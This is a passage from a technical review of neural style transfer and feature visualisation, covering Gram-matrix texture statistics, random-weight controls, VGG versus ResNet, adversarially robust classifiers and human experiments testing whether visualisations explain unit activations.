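Each position in a deep layer covers a large area of the image, so a "local" feature there can be large. Using only the first layer, Gatys and colleagues got images close to structured noise. Adding layers reproduced larger and larger structures, and with all layers up to the fourth pooling layer, the synthetic versions of natural textures were almost indistinguishable from the originals. When they started from an ordinary ImageNet photograph instead of a texture, the result contained recognisable fragments in a jumbled arrangement.

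Synthesised textures did not preserve the position of features in the source image, with one exception. A yellow box near the bottom left corner of a source image reappeared near the same corner of the synthesised textures. VGG pads its grids with zeros so that filters can operate at the edges, and some of its channels respond strongly only there. These channels can retain a little information about position even though the Gram matrix discards the positions themselves.

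### How many numbers a texture takes

A Gram matrix is symmetric, so $N$ channels give $N(N+1)/2$ different numbers, or 2,080 for 64 channels and 131,328 for 512. Using every layer up to the fourth pooling layer takes about 852,000 numbers, while using one layer at each scale takes about 177,000 with hardly any loss of quality. Even the smaller set has more numbers than a standard VGG input, which has 150,528.

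This suggests that the program might just be copying the example indirectly. As partial evidence against this, Gatys and colleagues compressed the description to about 10,000 numbers with little visible effect. Matching only the average activation of each channel, 1,024 numbers in all, was enough to produce interesting textures. But the concern has some basis. *Texture Representations in Deep Vision Models* (2026), which still uses this method to generate its textures, chose the number of optimisation steps so that the results would keep some of the original's content without becoming too similar to it.

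### Adding the losses together

Style transfer minimises a weighted sum:

$$L_{\text{total}}=\alpha L_{\text{content}}+\beta L_{\text{style}} .$$

*Image Style Transfer Using Convolutional Neural Networks* (Gatys, Ecker and Bethge, 2016) gives the settings that became standard. The layer name conv4_2 refers to the second convolutional layer of the fourth block.

| | Content loss | Style loss |
|---|---|---|
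| Target picture | Photograph | Painting |
| What must match | Each channel at each position | Gram matrix of each layer |
| Usual layers in VGG-19 | conv4_2 | conv1_1, conv2_1, conv3_1, conv4_1, conv5_1, equally weighted |
| Effect of rearranging the picture | Loss rises | Almost none |

The program resizes the painting to match the photograph, then runs both through the network once to record the targets. It then changes the new image in the usual small steps. In 2016, an image of about 512 by 512 pixels could take up to an hour to produce. The method has no separate regulariser, although Gatys and colleagues suggest that the style statistics of the lower layers may act as one.

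They also averaged the activations in each block, where VGG keeps only the largest, because the images came out slightly better. The network used to produce the images is therefore, strictly speaking, a modified version of the one that learned to classify photographs.

Usually no image brings both losses to zero, so the ratio $\alpha/\beta$ determines the compromise between them. At $10^{-4}$ the result was a textured version of the painting with hardly any of the photograph left, while at $10^{-1}$ the photograph was clear and the painting barely noticeable. Most of the published examples used ratios around $10^{-3}$. The content loss is a plain sum over channels and positions, whereas the style loss also divides by $4N_l^2M_l^2$, so the two are on different scales and a ratio of $10^{-3}$ doesn't mean that style counted a thousand times as much as content.

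The choice of content layer matters just as much. Gatys and colleagues rendered one photograph in the style of Lyonel Feininger's *Jesuiten III* twice, changing only that layer. With conv2_2, the painting's texture looked laid over the photograph. With conv4_2, the photograph's edges and colours changed to fit the painting, while the scene remained recognisable. Starting from the photograph or the painting instead of noise shifted the result slightly towards the starting picture but otherwise made little difference.

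### Why the Gram matrix works: matching distributions

*Demystifying Neural Style Transfer* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2017) showed that comparing Gram matrices, which had seemed an arbitrary choice, is a special case of a standard way to compare two samples.

We can treat each position in a layer as one data point whose coordinates are the activations of all $N$ channels at that position. We write this vector as $a(p)$ for the new image and $t(q)$ for the painting. Each image is then a cloud of $M$ points. The two clouds have the same distribution if they contain the same kinds of points in the same proportions, regardless of where in the image those points came from.

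The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares two clouds by picking a function $\varphi$, averaging it over each cloud and measuring the distance between the averages:

$$\text{MMD}^2=\Big\lVert \frac1M\sum_p \varphi(a(p))-\frac1M\sum_q\varphi(t(q))\Big\rVert^2 .$$

Expanding the square leaves only products of the form $\varphi(x)\cdot\varphi(y)$. A kernel $k(x,y)$ is a formula that gives this product directly, without computing $\varphi$.

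Now let $\varphi(x)$ be the list of all products $x_ix_j$ of two coordinates. Averaging these products over positions gives the Gram matrix divided by $M$. The kernel is

$$k(x,y)=\sum_{i,j}x_ix_j\,y_iy_j=(x\cdot y)^2,$$

a polynomial kernel of the second order. The squared difference between two Gram matrices is therefore

$$\sum_{i,j}(G_{ij}-T_{ij})^2=\sum_{p,p'}\big(a(p)\cdot a(p')\big)^2+\sum_{q,q'}\big(t(q)\cdot t(q')\big)^2-2\sum_{p,q}\big(a(p)\cdot t(q)\big)^2,$$

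which equals $M^2\,\text{MMD}^2$, so that $E_l=\text{MMD}^2/4N^2$. In the stroke example, the alternating picture has points $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ in equal numbers, and the cross-hatched picture has $(1,1)$ and $(0,0)$. The squared MMD between them is 0.5, and dividing by 16 gives the same style loss as before.

If style transfer works by aligning distributions, other ways of aligning them should work too. Li and colleagues tried a linear kernel, which compares only the average activation of each channel, a Gaussian kernel, and a loss that matches each channel's mean and standard deviation. All three produced reasonable but different-looking results. In deep layers, the linear kernel produced thicker strokes than the polynomial kernel. They compared the images by eye and picked each method's weight by hand, but the results seem enough to show that pairwise products aren't essential.

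This is somewhat surprising, because in the stroke example each channel has the same mean and standard deviation in the alternating picture as in the cross-hatched one, so a loss that uses only those numbers is zero. The next layer probably makes up for this, because a filter there can respond directly to crossing strokes, and its average activation would then differ between the two pictures. If so, the learned channels account for much of the effect that people tend to credit to the Gram matrix.

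### Drifting contrast and histogram losses

Two different distributions can have the same Gram matrix. Risser, Wilmot and Barnes (2017), in *Stable and Controllable Neural Texture Synthesis and Style Transfer Using Histogram Losses*, explain this with a single channel, where the Gram matrix is one number. Divided by the number of positions, it is

$$\frac{G}{M}=\mu^2+\sigma^2,$$

with $\mu$ the mean activation and $\sigma$ its standard deviation. A uniform grey of 0.707 has $\mu^2=0.5$ and no variation. An image that is half black and half white has $\mu^2=0.25$ and $\sigma^2=0.25$. Both give 0.5, so nothing in the loss stops the program from trading brightness for contrast.

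Risser and colleagues use this to explain a familiar defect in which contrast and brightness drift across the synthesised image, more visibly in large outputs. Real layers have many correlated channels, which might have prevented such trade-offs, so the researchers generated random distributions with up to 64 channels. For each, they searched for another distribution with the same Gram matrix but different variances, and they found one every time. This shows that the loss permits the drift, though their calculation assumes that some image produces the required activations.

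Their remedy is a histogram loss. For each channel, the program ranks the activations in the new image and replaces each with the activation of the same rank in the source. It then penalises the distance between the original values $O$ and the replaced values $R(O)$:

$$L_{\text{histogram}}=\sum_l\gamma_l\,\lVert O_l-R(O_l)\rVert^2,$$

where $\gamma_l$ is a weight. If the source channel is $(1,0,1,0)$ and the new image has $(0.9, 0.2, 0.6, 0.1)$, the two largest values become 1 and the others 0. The loss is $0.01+0.04+0.16+0.01=0.22$. The program treats the replaced values as constants when it computes the gradient, then works out new ones at the next step.

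Applying this at one deep layer stabilised the contrast but blurred sharp changes of colour, and adding it at the first layer reduced the blurring. Histograms alone sometimes broke up small structures, so Risser and colleagues kept the Gram loss as well. The stroke example suggests one reason, which is that a histogram describes one channel at a time. In that example, each channel contains two ones and two zeros whether the strokes cross or not.

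In *A Sliced Wasserstein Loss for Neural Texture Synthesis*, Heitz, Vanhoey and colleagues (2020) avoid this by taking histograms along random mixtures of channels. The program projects every point in the cloud onto a random direction, sorts the results for both images and compares the sorted lists. Adding the two stroke channels, for example, gives $(1,1,1,1)$ for alternating strokes and $(2,0,2,0)$ for crossed ones, so the sorted lists differ. Averaged over all directions, the loss is zero only if the two distributions are identical. In the paper's examples, it removed the oscillating contrast but took roughly two to three times as much computation as the Gram loss.

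It is less clear that a better match gives a better imitation of a painting. Kalischek, Wegner and Schindler (2021), in *In the light of feature distributions*, extended the mean-and-variance approach to the first five moments, which also capture properties such as how lopsided a distribution is. They asked 56 people which of six methods had best transferred the style, over combinations of 31 content images and 20 paintings and drawings. Their own method received 587 of 2,704 votes (21.7%) and the original Gram method 533 (19.7%), a gap that could plausibly be due to chance. Their method also matches each channel separately, to save computation, so the study doesn't test matching the full distribution. Still, if the missing statistics were very important to viewers, the Gram method, the oldest of the six, would probably have placed lower than second.

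### Brick walls and other long-range structure

Matching distributions perfectly would not restore the layout. Heitz and colleagues give the example of features arranged in a checkerboard, where their loss can reproduce the right number of each feature but not their arrangement.

The standard example in the Gram literature is a brick wall, whose synthesised version has brick-like material everywhere but no regular rows. Units in deeper layers cover more of the image, but when Berger and Memisevic used layers up to the fifth pooling layer, where a unit's input covered the entire image, the result was still mostly unstructured. They argue that to capture regularity from which features occur together at a single position, a layer would need many shifted copies of each feature, and that it has too few channels for this.

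So they compared channels at different positions. For a horizontal shift $\delta$, the new statistic is essentially

$$G^{\delta}_{ij}=\frac1M\sum_p a_i(p)\,a_j(p+\delta).$$

After a shift of one position, the horizontal strokes in $(1,0,1,0)$ never overlap with the original strokes, while those in $(1,1,0,0)$ overlap once, so the comparison now distinguishes two arrangements that had identical Gram matrices. Adding several horizontal and vertical shifts produced much more regular walls but took about 80% longer. When the researchers used a photograph of a face as the texture, the shifted version kept the eyes aligned and the chin below the mouth. *Texture Mixing by Interpolating Deep Statistics via Gaussian Models* (2018) likewise reports that Gram matrices failed on non-local structure where two other correlation measures succeeded.

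These fixes make the method better at texture, but they also change what counts as style. As the style loss includes more spatial relations, it imposes more of the source picture's layout on the result, even though the content loss is supposed to control layout. When Berger and Memisevic transferred one season to another in landscapes, their results were similar to those of the original method, with somewhat better sky colour and branches.

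### Content and style overlap

The texture work of Gatys and colleagues is the best evidence that VGG does not cleanly separate the objects in a picture from their appearance, despite what the names of the two losses suggest. They computed Gram matrices for the ImageNet training photographs and trained a linear classifier to identify the object from the Gram matrix alone. With Gram matrices from the fifth pooling layer, the classifier had the correct label among its top five predictions for 87.7% of test photographs, compared with 88.6% for the full network.

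So statistics that discard layout contain nearly everything VGG needs to classify a picture. Gatys and colleagues had expected something like this, because the label of a photograph doesn't depend on where the object is. But it fits poorly with their later explanation of style transfer, that learning to recognise objects forces a network to separate content from appearance. A simpler account is that the content loss retains positions and the style loss averages over them. This difference is built into the formulas, so it would hold even if the network had not learned to separate content from appearance.

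Information also leaks in the other direction. In one of Kalischek and colleagues' comparisons, the red of a parrot in the content photograph showed through in the Gram method's result, although colour was supposed to come from the painting. Gatys and colleagues point out that one can't render a picture in the style of *The Starry Night* without image structures that look like the stars. It isn't obvious whether those structures belong to the painting's style or its content.

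### From texture to painting

The results do support the narrower claim that simple statistics of the channels VGG learned from photographs can reproduce the colours, strokes and small shapes of many paintings well enough for people to notice the resemblance. This is interesting because features learned for sorting photographs might well have missed most of what is distinctive about paint. However, the evidence is mainly published examples and votes between methods, and a vote for the best of six images doesn't establish that any of them is good.

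Style transfer's statistics can also be computed from channels that weren't trained on photographs. In *GramStatTexNet*, DuTell, Yun and colleagues (2026) computed Gram matrices from a bank of hand-built filters at several scales and orientations. On 141 texture images, their method was roughly as good as the VGG version with one-thirtieth as many statistics. VGG did better on similarity measures based on deep networks, some of which share its features, while the hand-built filters did better on classical measures. The images showed textures such as stripes and veins, so the result may not extend to painted portraits. But together with reports that even a layer of untrained random filters can synthesise textures, it makes the success of style transfer weaker evidence for anything specific that VGG learned. Gram matrices also don't fully capture how people sort textures. In *Perceptual misalignment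 of texture representations in convolutional neural networks*, de Paolis, Anselmi and colleagues (2026) found that Gram matrices from 12 networks recovered at most about half the information in human texture labels.

An art historian would mean more by style than the style loss measures. Gatys and colleagues include composition and choice of subject in style, along with brushwork, colour and dominant shapes, and they describe their own test of success as neither mathematically precise nor universally agreed. The Gram matrix leaves out composition almost entirely. It is also computed from one picture, so it can't separate what is typical of van Gogh from what is peculiar to *The Starry Night*. Their Picasso example uses a nude from 1910, when Picasso was breaking figures into planes. Style transfer applies the painting's colours and small angular shapes to the houses of Tübingen, but the content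 loss keeps the houses arranged as they were in the photograph.

Painters also treat different parts of a picture differently, but a single Gram matrix pools the whole canvas. Risser and colleagues observe that many pictures are collections of separate textures. To transfer the treatment of eyes to eyes and lips to lips, they had someone paint masks over both pictures to mark the corresponding regions, then computed separate statistics for each region. Their method could then transfer facial features as well as colour and brushwork, but it relied on a person to match the parts of the two faces.

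## Experiments that change the network

Changing one thing about a network and generating the picture again can show how much of the picture comes from learning. Researchers have replaced trained weights with random numbers, swapped one architecture for another, changed the training objective and trained on different photographs. The random-weight control is the most important. An effect that also appears with random weights is not evidence about what the network learned, however good the picture looks, because it could come from the architecture, the losses or the regulariser.

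### Textures from random filters

Gatys and colleagues tried this control in their texture paper, using VGG's architecture with random weights. Texture synthesis failed, and they concluded that learned filters were "crucial for texture generation".

Gatys and Bethge soon helped overturn that conclusion. In *Texture Synthesis Using Shallow Convolutional Networks with Random Filters*, Ustyuzhaninov, Brendel and colleagues (2016) used a single convolutional layer with random filters. Their best version had 128 filters at each of eight sizes, from 3 by 3 to 55 by 55 pixels. They matched Gram matrices in the usual way, and the textures often rivalled VGG's. Some were better, especially very regular ones such as brick walls and grids. Random filters also did at least as well as filters of the same size that the researchers had derived from ImageNet photographs. The researchers suspect that the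 earlier attempt failed because the optimiser stopped too soon, a problem they avoided by multiplying the loss by ten million. In *What Does It Take to Generate Natural Textures?*, Ustyuzhaninov, Brendel and colleagues (2017) concluded that good textures don't require depth, pooling or training.

Mongia, Kumar and colleagues (2016), in *On Random Weights for Texture Generation in One Layer CNNs*, showed mathematically why this works for one layer without the step that sets negative totals to zero. A short calculation gives the idea. For a greyscale image, and ignoring the edges, the Gram matrix of such a layer is

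$$G_{ij}=\sum_{\delta,\delta'}w_i(\delta)\,w_j(\delta')\,R(\delta'-\delta),\qquad R(s)=\sum_p x(p)\,x(p+s).$$

$R(s)$ measures how well the image matches a copy of itself shifted by $s$. The filters only determine how $G$ combines the values of $R$, so any sufficiently varied set of filters captures the same information about the image.

The rows of pixels $(1,0,1,0)$ and $(1,1,0,0)$, each joined end to end in a loop, both have $R(0)=2$, but $R(1)$ is 0 for the first and 1 for the second. If a filter has weights $u$ and $v$ on neighbouring pixels, its squared responses sum to $2u^2+2v^2$ for the first row and $2u^2+2v^2+2uv$ for the second. These sums differ whenever both weights are nonzero, whether the weights are trained or random. This may also explain the brick walls, because a filter 55 pixels wide compares points up to 54 pixels apart, much as Berger and Memisevic did by adding shifted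 comparisons.

However, the random filters produced less varied textures than VGG did. Images made from different starting points resembled the example, and therefore one another, more closely. Ustyuzhaninov and colleagues saw a few deeper random networks reproduce the example exactly, so some of the apparent quality may be copying. The comparison also partly reflects which loss is easier to optimise. For grid textures, the images made with random filters had a lower VGG loss than the images optimised for that loss, so the VGG optimisation had got stuck.

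### Reconstruction and style transfer without training

In *A Powerful Generative Model Using Random Weights for the Deep Image Representation*, He, Wang and Hopcroft (2016) tried reconstruction, texture synthesis and style transfer with an untrained VGG-19. They recovered photographs accurately from every convolutional layer, and rough contours from the first two fully connected layers. They did worse with the trained network, rarely recovering even the contours from its fifth pooling layer, and doubling the number of steps to 4,000 didn't help.

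An untrained network can give a better reconstruction of an image than a trained one, so a good reconstruction is poor evidence of learning. Random filters scramble an image without discarding much of it, whereas a classifier learns to ignore differences that don't affect the label. When a trained network's reconstruction is worse, the missing detail may be what training removed, but the optimisation may also have been harder.

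For style transfer, He and colleagues used five well-known paintings, including *The Starry Night* and *The Scream*. They judged the untrained and trained networks' pictures comparable, though the trained network's had slightly smoother lines and textures. In texture synthesis, the trained network was slightly better at neatly arranged patterns.

Their network was not quite random, because at each layer they sampled several sets of random weights and kept the set that best reconstructed a photograph of a monkey. They also took content from conv2_2, an early layer that preserves most of the pixels, whereas Gatys and colleagues used conv4_2. The experiment is therefore a much better test of the style loss than of content taken from deep layers.

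Evans infers from style transfer that training on photographs taught the network features general enough to capture the low-level structure of paintings. The random-weight results show that this does not follow, because untrained features capture that structure too. Training seems to add only a modest improvement in regularity and smoothness.

### Why VGG beats ResNet

Architecture makes a bigger difference, and better classifiers are not necessarily better at style transfer. In *Rethinking and Improving the Robustness of Image Style Transfer*, Wang, Li and Vasconcelos (2021) compared VGG-19 with ResNet-50, testing each with trained and with random weights. VGG worked even with random weights, whereas the trained ResNet transferred mostly colours and gave noisy pictures, and the random ResNet failed altogether.

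The next experiments modified the random ResNet one component at a time. Removing the residual connections, which add each block's input to its output, brought the results much closer to VGG's. Further changes to filters, blocks and pooling helped a little more. Restoring the residual connections to this VGG-like network eliminated the improvement.

Their explanation starts from the formula for a block's output,

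$$F^{l}=\max\big(0,\;R(F^{l-1})+F^{l-1}\big),$$

where $R$ now stands for the layers inside the block. $F^{l-1}$ is never negative, so a large activation stays large unless the block subtracts something of similar size. By the deep layers, a few channels dominate. The Gram matrix multiplies activations together and the style loss squares the differences, which makes the imbalance worse. Suppose one channel has an activation of 10 and another has 1. Their diagonal entries in the Gram matrix are 100 and 1. A 10% error in the first entry adds 100 to the sum of squared differences, while losing the second channel entirely adds only 1 through its diagonal entry. The optimiser therefore reproduces a few strong patterns and neglects the rest of the style.

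The remedy is to smooth the activations before computing the losses, leaving the network itself unchanged:

$$\sigma\big(a_i(p)\big)=\frac{e^{a_i(p)}}{\sum_{j,q}e^{a_j(q)}}.$$

Wang and colleagues asked online workers which of two images more closely resembled the style picture. The table gives the share of workers who chose the image made with smoothing.

| Comparison | Trained weights | Random weights |
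|---|---|---|
| Smoothed ResNet against plain ResNet | 83.0% | 84.3% |
| Smoothed Inception against plain Inception | 65.3% | 89.3% |
| Smoothed VGG against plain VGG | 51.7% | 55.7% |
| Smoothed ResNet against plain VGG | 66.7% | 76.7% |

Smoothing clearly helps networks with peaked activations and makes little difference to VGG. Wang and colleagues also conclude that architecture matters more than learned weights for style transfer. The votes are not a direct test of this, because none of the comparisons was between a trained and an untrained network.

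Their explanation of why smoothing works may also be incomplete. They report that multiplying the activations by a small constant helped too, but this leaves the dominant channels just as dominant. It does change the balance between the content and style losses, because the content loss scales with the square of the activations and the style loss with the fourth power. Some of the benefit of smoothing might come from a similar change in balance.

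A ResNet can also do style transfer without any change to its architecture. In *Adversarially Robust Neural Style Transfer*, Nakano (2019) replaced the weights of a standard ResNet-50 with those of one trained adversarially, to give the same classification under small worst-case changes to the image. The results were much better, though they had more artefacts than VGG's. Nakano suggested that standard ResNets rely heavily on patterns that predict the label but mean nothing to people, so matching those patterns produces pictures that look wrong. However, VGG is only slightly more robust than a standard ResNet, so robustness may not fully explain why VGG does style transfer better.

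In a reply to Nakano, Ilyas and colleagues proposed that what matters is the robustness of the layers used for the style loss. For a layer $f$ they measured

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\max_{x'}\lVert f(x')-f(x_1)\rVert\big]}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert f(x_1)-f(x_2)\rVert},$$

where $x'$ is any image within a small distance of $x_1$, and $x_1$ and $x_2$ are two photographs. A low value means that small changes to the image barely affect the layer. The first few layers of VGG were almost as stable as those of the adversarially trained ResNet, and style transfer from a single layer worked best with stable layers. It failed with VGG's later ones. A standard ResNet was perfectly adequate for the content loss.

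This explanation is promising, but the measurements covered only trained networks, so they don't explain why a random VGG works. A failed style transfer is weak evidence that a ResNet has learned poor features, because smoothing fixes much of the problem without changing any weights. Better classifiers also don't necessarily make better pictures. When Wang and colleagues moved the residual connection to reduce the peaks, ImageNet accuracy fell from 76% to 62%.

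### Training against small perturbations

Adversarial training changes what the network learns to do. It minimises the loss on each photograph after the worst small change $\delta$:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon}L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big].$$

*Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* (Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues, 2019) compared ResNet-50s with standard and adversarial training. The researchers altered one photograph until its activations in the second-to-last layer matched those of an unrelated photograph. With the standard network, the altered photograph usually still looked like the original, whereas with the adversarially trained network it came to look like the unrelated one. This held for different starting images and for photographs of objects outside the training categories.

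They then maximised single activations in that layer without a regulariser. The standard network gave abstract or meaningless patterns, while the adversarially trained one gave recognisable features that stayed the same across starting images and also appeared in the photographs that activated the unit most. When they started from a photograph and stopped early, they added the feature to the existing scene. Maximising one unit put stripes on animals, and maximising another gave them red limbs.

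These results make the pictures much stronger evidence of what the network represents, because the stripes couldn't have come from a regulariser. But Engstrom and colleagues describe adversarial training as a prior that encourages the network to ignore the small changes that people ignore. The assumption about what images should look like is therefore introduced when the network is trained, rather than when the picture is optimised. The pictures are faithful to the adversarially trained network, but they don't show that a standard ResNet has the same features in hidden form.

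Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, used the same approach to generate whole objects, fill in missing parts of photographs and turn sketches into realistic animals. Their ImageNet classifier was right only 45% of the time, so good pictures don't require an especially accurate network. Its images scored better than those of BigGAN, a network trained to generate images, on the Inception Score (259.0 against 233.1), but much worse on the Fréchet Inception Distance (36.0 against 7.4, where lower is better).

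The researchers' explanation is that the first measure rewards images that a separate classifier labels confidently, and images optimised for one classifier tend to do well on others. They also started each image from random noise with the same averages and pixel correlations as photographs of the target class, so the starting point already contained rough information about colour and layout. Evans, whose examples of class images come from this work, calls it "important and surprising" that they resemble animals. The resemblance is surprising, but the network had learned more than how to tell the animals apart.

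### Why robust gradients look meaningful

Ordinary training leaves a network's gradient partly undetermined. Suppose every photograph has $x_2=0$. The two-input unit $3x_1+4x_2$ then gives the same output as $3x_1$ on every photograph, so the choice between them doesn't affect accuracy. But the first unit's gradient is $(3,4)$, which points mostly along $x_2$, a direction in which photographs never vary. *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026) cites Srinivas and Fleuret's more general result that one can alter a standard classifier's gradients arbitrarily without affecting its loss or accuracy.

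Adversarial training favours the second unit. An input change of length 0.1 can shift the first unit's output by 0.5 but the second's by only 0.3. The useless weight increases the worst-case shift, so training pushes that weight towards zero. The remaining gradient, $(3,0)$, points along the direction in which photographs differ.

*Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (Srinivas and Bordt, 2023) gives a theory along these lines. If a network is more robust to changes that lead away from realistic images than to changes that turn one realistic image into another, its gradients will point approximately along the realistic changes. Too much robustness affects both accuracy and how natural the gradients look. The paper measures naturalness by comparing the gradients with those of generative models, which is only a proxy for how they look to people. *What Do Adversarially Robust Models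 Look At?* (2019) reports that adversarially robust networks rely more on larger structures and less on fine texture, which would also make their images easier to read.

Adversarially trained networks do not necessarily categorise images as people do. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) tested four such classifiers with 1,008 images, using a generator to keep the images fairly natural. For each image, two of the classifiers strongly favoured different labels. They asked 60 people to choose between those two labels. The majority view of other participants predicted a person's choice at least 85% of the time, while each classifier predicted it about half the time.

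The four classifiers had to average 50%, since on every image one classifier in the pair agrees with the person and the other doesn't. None of the four did clearly better than the rest, which is more informative than the average. Another 17 adversarially trained classifiers, which were not used to make the images, agreed with people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time.

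Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, studied the full set of images that a network confidently assigns to a class. They started from random noise and followed the gradient until the network was 90% confident, then estimated how many independent directions the resulting images varied in. For a standard ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the estimate was over 130,000 out of 150,528, compared with roughly 20 for photographs of a class. Adversarially trained networks had fewer directions, but even the most robust of the 18 networks compared still accepted vastly more images than people would. Only a few classes with unusually few directions gave images that resembled the object. A recognisable picture of a dog made by gradient ascent therefore doesn't show that the network's "dog" category contains only dog-like images.

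### Dogs, arches and windows

Training data clearly affects what DeepDream produces. According to Evans, networks trained on ImageNet produce mostly dogs, while those trained on Places, a collection of scene photographs, produce arches and windows. Networks with random weights couldn't produce this difference, so the subject matter of the pictures is good evidence of learning even where their texture is not.

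Evans suggests that DeepDream reflects "the distinctions the network cares most about". This is plausible given how many dog breeds ImageNet includes, but Places differs from ImageNet in its photographs as well as its labels. Dogs could dominate because the network must distinguish between breeds, or because it saw so many dogs. Training two networks on the same photographs, one with 120 dog labels and the other with a single dog label, would help separate these explanations.

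The difficulty of the task also affects what a network learns. Santurkar and colleagues trained classifiers only to distinguish horses from zebras, then altered photographs of horses to maximise the zebra score. This usually added stripes. But they had difficulty with one form of adversarial training, and they attribute this to the classifier relying on backgrounds instead of the animals. When a simple cue is enough to predict the label, the network may learn little about what the object looks like.

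### Transformers and recent models

A vision transformer can pass information between any two patches of an image from the first layer onwards. In *What do Vision Transformers Learn?*, Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues (2022) applied feature visualisation to 38 transformers, using a smoothness penalty and random changes to position, colour and noise. They got interpretable images from the feed-forward layers, which process each patch separately, but not from the keys, queries and values, which determine how information moves between patches. In their main network the feed-forward layers have 3,072 units, four times as many as the key, query and value layers, and they suggest that these smaller layers pack several features into each unit.

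This may partly explain why Zhu and Cangelosi found transformer images so diffuse. For the intermediate layers, they visualised entries in the network's hidden states rather than the wide feed-forward layers.

The successful images progressed with depth from edges and textures to parts and then whole objects, as in convolutional networks. The small reach of early convolutional units can't explain this progression in transformers, so the result strengthens the case that training causes it. It doesn't prove it, because deeper layers can compute more complicated functions in any network. Transformer units also stayed surprisingly local. For example, one responded to the gravel in a photograph but not to the lizard standing on it. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025), which uses sparse autoencoders instead, also reports features for lines, colours, textures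 and objects in three transformers.

The training objective also affects what units respond to. Ghiasi and colleagues found that CLIP, which learns to match images with captions, had units for abstract themes such as music and death, whereas the transformers trained only on images had units for physical objects and shapes.

Fort and Whitaker (2025), in *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, made detailed scenes with standard CLIP transformers, without adversarial training. They built each image as a sum of layers at every resolution from 1 by 1 to 224 by 224 pixels and adjusted all of them at once:

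$$x=\tfrac12+\tfrac12\tanh\Big(\sum_{r}\mathrm{resize}_{224}(P_r)\Big).$$

With a prompt such as "a photo of a volcanic eruption in Iceland", the method produced a recognisable volcano in 100 steps. It could also do style transfer. Fort and Whitaker conclude that such networks contain rich generative knowledge, but removing parts of the method shows how much its constraints contribute. Optimising the pixels directly gave noise. Adding random shifts, noise and several CLIP models gave only partial structure. Coherent pictures appeared once they added the multiple resolutions.

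The volcano must have come from CLIP, since a sum of resolutions doesn't favour volcanoes over cathedrals. The natural balance of coarse and fine detail could come largely from the constraint. Some CLIP models were particularly bad at making images, for no obvious reason. *Readout Representation* (2025), which used an untrained network as the regulariser, also describes reconstructions from a CLIP network as unstable and often a single flat colour. CLIP's success is weak evidence about learning without art, because the captioned internet images it learned from include plenty of art.

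In *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One*, Wybitul, Rando and colleagues (2026) applied the multi-resolution method to Gemma 3, a language model that also accepts images. They took the activations for a word such as "Jupiter" at a chosen layer, then optimised an image to produce similar activations there. They had GPT-5 name what the images showed. Given a hint such as "what season", it recognised more than half of the animals and 70% of the seasons at layer 1. Guessing among the four seasons would succeed about a quarter of the time. Without hints, it reliably recognised only animals.

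The result is good evidence that Gemma represents some words and the corresponding images in similar ways. "Layer 1" belongs to the language model, which receives the image after a separately trained vision network has processed it, so the result is not evidence that a shallow visual layer can represent a whole animal. Failures are harder to interpret, as Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge, because the optimiser may have missed an image that would have worked.

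## Tests of whether the visualisations explain responses to ordinary photographs

People usually visualise a unit to learn how it responds to ordinary photographs. If this works, people who have seen the visualisation should predict which photographs will excite the unit better than people who haven't. Experiments show that visualisations do help, but seeing photographs that strongly excite the unit helps at least as much, and the benefit of visualisations nearly vanishes when the prediction task gets slightly harder.

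### Choosing between two photographs

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) reports the first such test on units in the middle of a network. On each trial, a participant saw two ImageNet photographs, one from among those that most activated a GoogLeNet channel and one from among those that least activated it, and had to pick the one that activated it more. Guessing would be right half the time. Beside the photographs were nine reference images with very high activations and nine with very low ones. Some participants saw reference images made with the method in *Feature Visualization*, while others saw more photographs.

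The researchers included the natural references as a simple baseline and expected the synthetic ones to do better. In the first experiment, with ten people, accuracy was 92% with natural references, 82% with synthetic ones and close to chance without references. People were also more confident with natural references and gave correct answers about 3.7 seconds faster.

The visualisations can't reflect only the regulariser's assumptions about images, because they would then carry no information about the particular channel and couldn't have raised accuracy by some 30 percentage points, to 82%. That figure may be high, though. In a second experiment with 23 people, the same arrangement of 18 references gave 72% with synthetic images and 91% with photographs. With a single strongly activating reference, the format used in many publications, the scores were 65% and 73%.

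Experience with neural networks made no significant difference. Neither did replacing randomly chosen channels with ones that looked especially easy to interpret. This is mildly reassuring about the hand-picked examples in publications, although a small experiment could easily miss a modest difference. Borowski and colleagues also looked at individual trials and were often surprised that participants had found the right answer.

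One could object that photographs have an unfair advantage as references because the participants are also choosing between photographs. Borowski and colleagues reply that this is the right test because the method is meant to explain responses to natural images. That seems correct if the question is which references are more useful, but the result doesn't show that photographs give people a better idea of what causes the response. If a unit responds to beaks, and most of the photographs that excite it show birds on grass, a participant who picks the photograph with more grass will often be correct without knowing that the unit responds to beaks.

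### Covering part of a photograph

A test of whether optimisation separates causes from correlates must keep the correlates the same. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021), Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues did this by showing people two copies of one photograph that strongly excited a GoogLeNet channel. A plain square of 90 by 90 pixels covered part of each copy. In one copy, the square was placed where it reduced the channel's activation most, and in the other, where it left the activation highest. Participants looked at nine reference images and chose the copy they thought would excite the channel more. Someone who knows that a channel responds to beaks, for example, should choose the copy with the beak showing.

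Fifty online participants saw each kind of reference. Accuracy was 67% with synthetic images. It was between 66% and 67% with photographs, with a mixture of photographs and synthetic images, and with photographs blurred everywhere except at the most important patch. People who saw no references scored 60%. Two of the researchers who designed the test also took it, and they scored only a few percentage points higher than the online participants.

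People score well without references because they can guess sensibly. Always choosing the copy that leaves the main object visible was right 63% of the time, as was always choosing the copy that leaves the more varied part of the picture visible. So about 10 of the 17 points by which people with synthetic references beat chance required no information about the channel.

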